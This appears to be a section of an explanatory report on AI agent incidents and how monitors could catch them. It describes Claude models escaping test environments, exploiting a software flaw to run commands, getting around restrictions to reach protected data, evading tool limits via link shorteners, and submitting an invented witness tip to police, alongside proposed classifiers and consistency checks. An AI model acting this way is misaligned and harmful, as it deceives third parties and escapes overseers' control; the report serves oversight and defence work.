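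In another test, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each tool call without the earlier log. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. An operator could similarly have a monitor judge the tool results before it reads the agent's reasoning. For a trading agent, the monitor might decide whether a headline was credible before reading why the agent had trusted it.

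Since the incidents, Anthropic has introduced a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its slower monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents.

Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

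Almost all the evidence on these incidents comes from Anthropic. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine that case. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for witnesses. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. The police system had marked it as spam, so nobody had investigated it.

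Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

The rule that would have caught the earlier break-ins would not have helped here, because the model was supposed to use the internet. A detector would have needed to recognise that submitting this particular form was inappropriate. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) explains that the written instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

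A consistency check might have caught the tip. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description", but the website contained no description of the killer. The model also wrote as a witness, which a language model cannot be. Ordinary software could have sent every form submission to an LLM monitor, which could have compared the text with the page and held any submission containing an invented claim.

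The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach protected data, or used link-shortening services to avoid a tool's limits. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

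These cases became known after the search of 481 million transcripts, for which the reported result covered only incidents at least as serious as the four already known. A search for severe intrusions can leave many smaller problems unreported. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

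### A mistaken transfer

Some errors are obvious as soon as they happen, but by then it is too late to stop them. In February 2026, a cryptocurrency trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small sum to a stranger who had asked for money, but instead sent tokens worth about $250,000. The bot then announced the mistake on social media.

Two of the simplest checks on a decision log could have flagged this transfer. One compares the amount the agent intended to send with the amount in its tool call. The other measures the transfer as a share of the agent's holdings, which would catch the error even if the agent had misunderstood its own balance. To stop the transfer, either check would have had to run before the agent signed the transaction, because blockchain transfers normally cannot be reversed. A fixed cap on gifts to strangers would also have stopped it, without requiring a baseline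 of the agent's normal behaviour.
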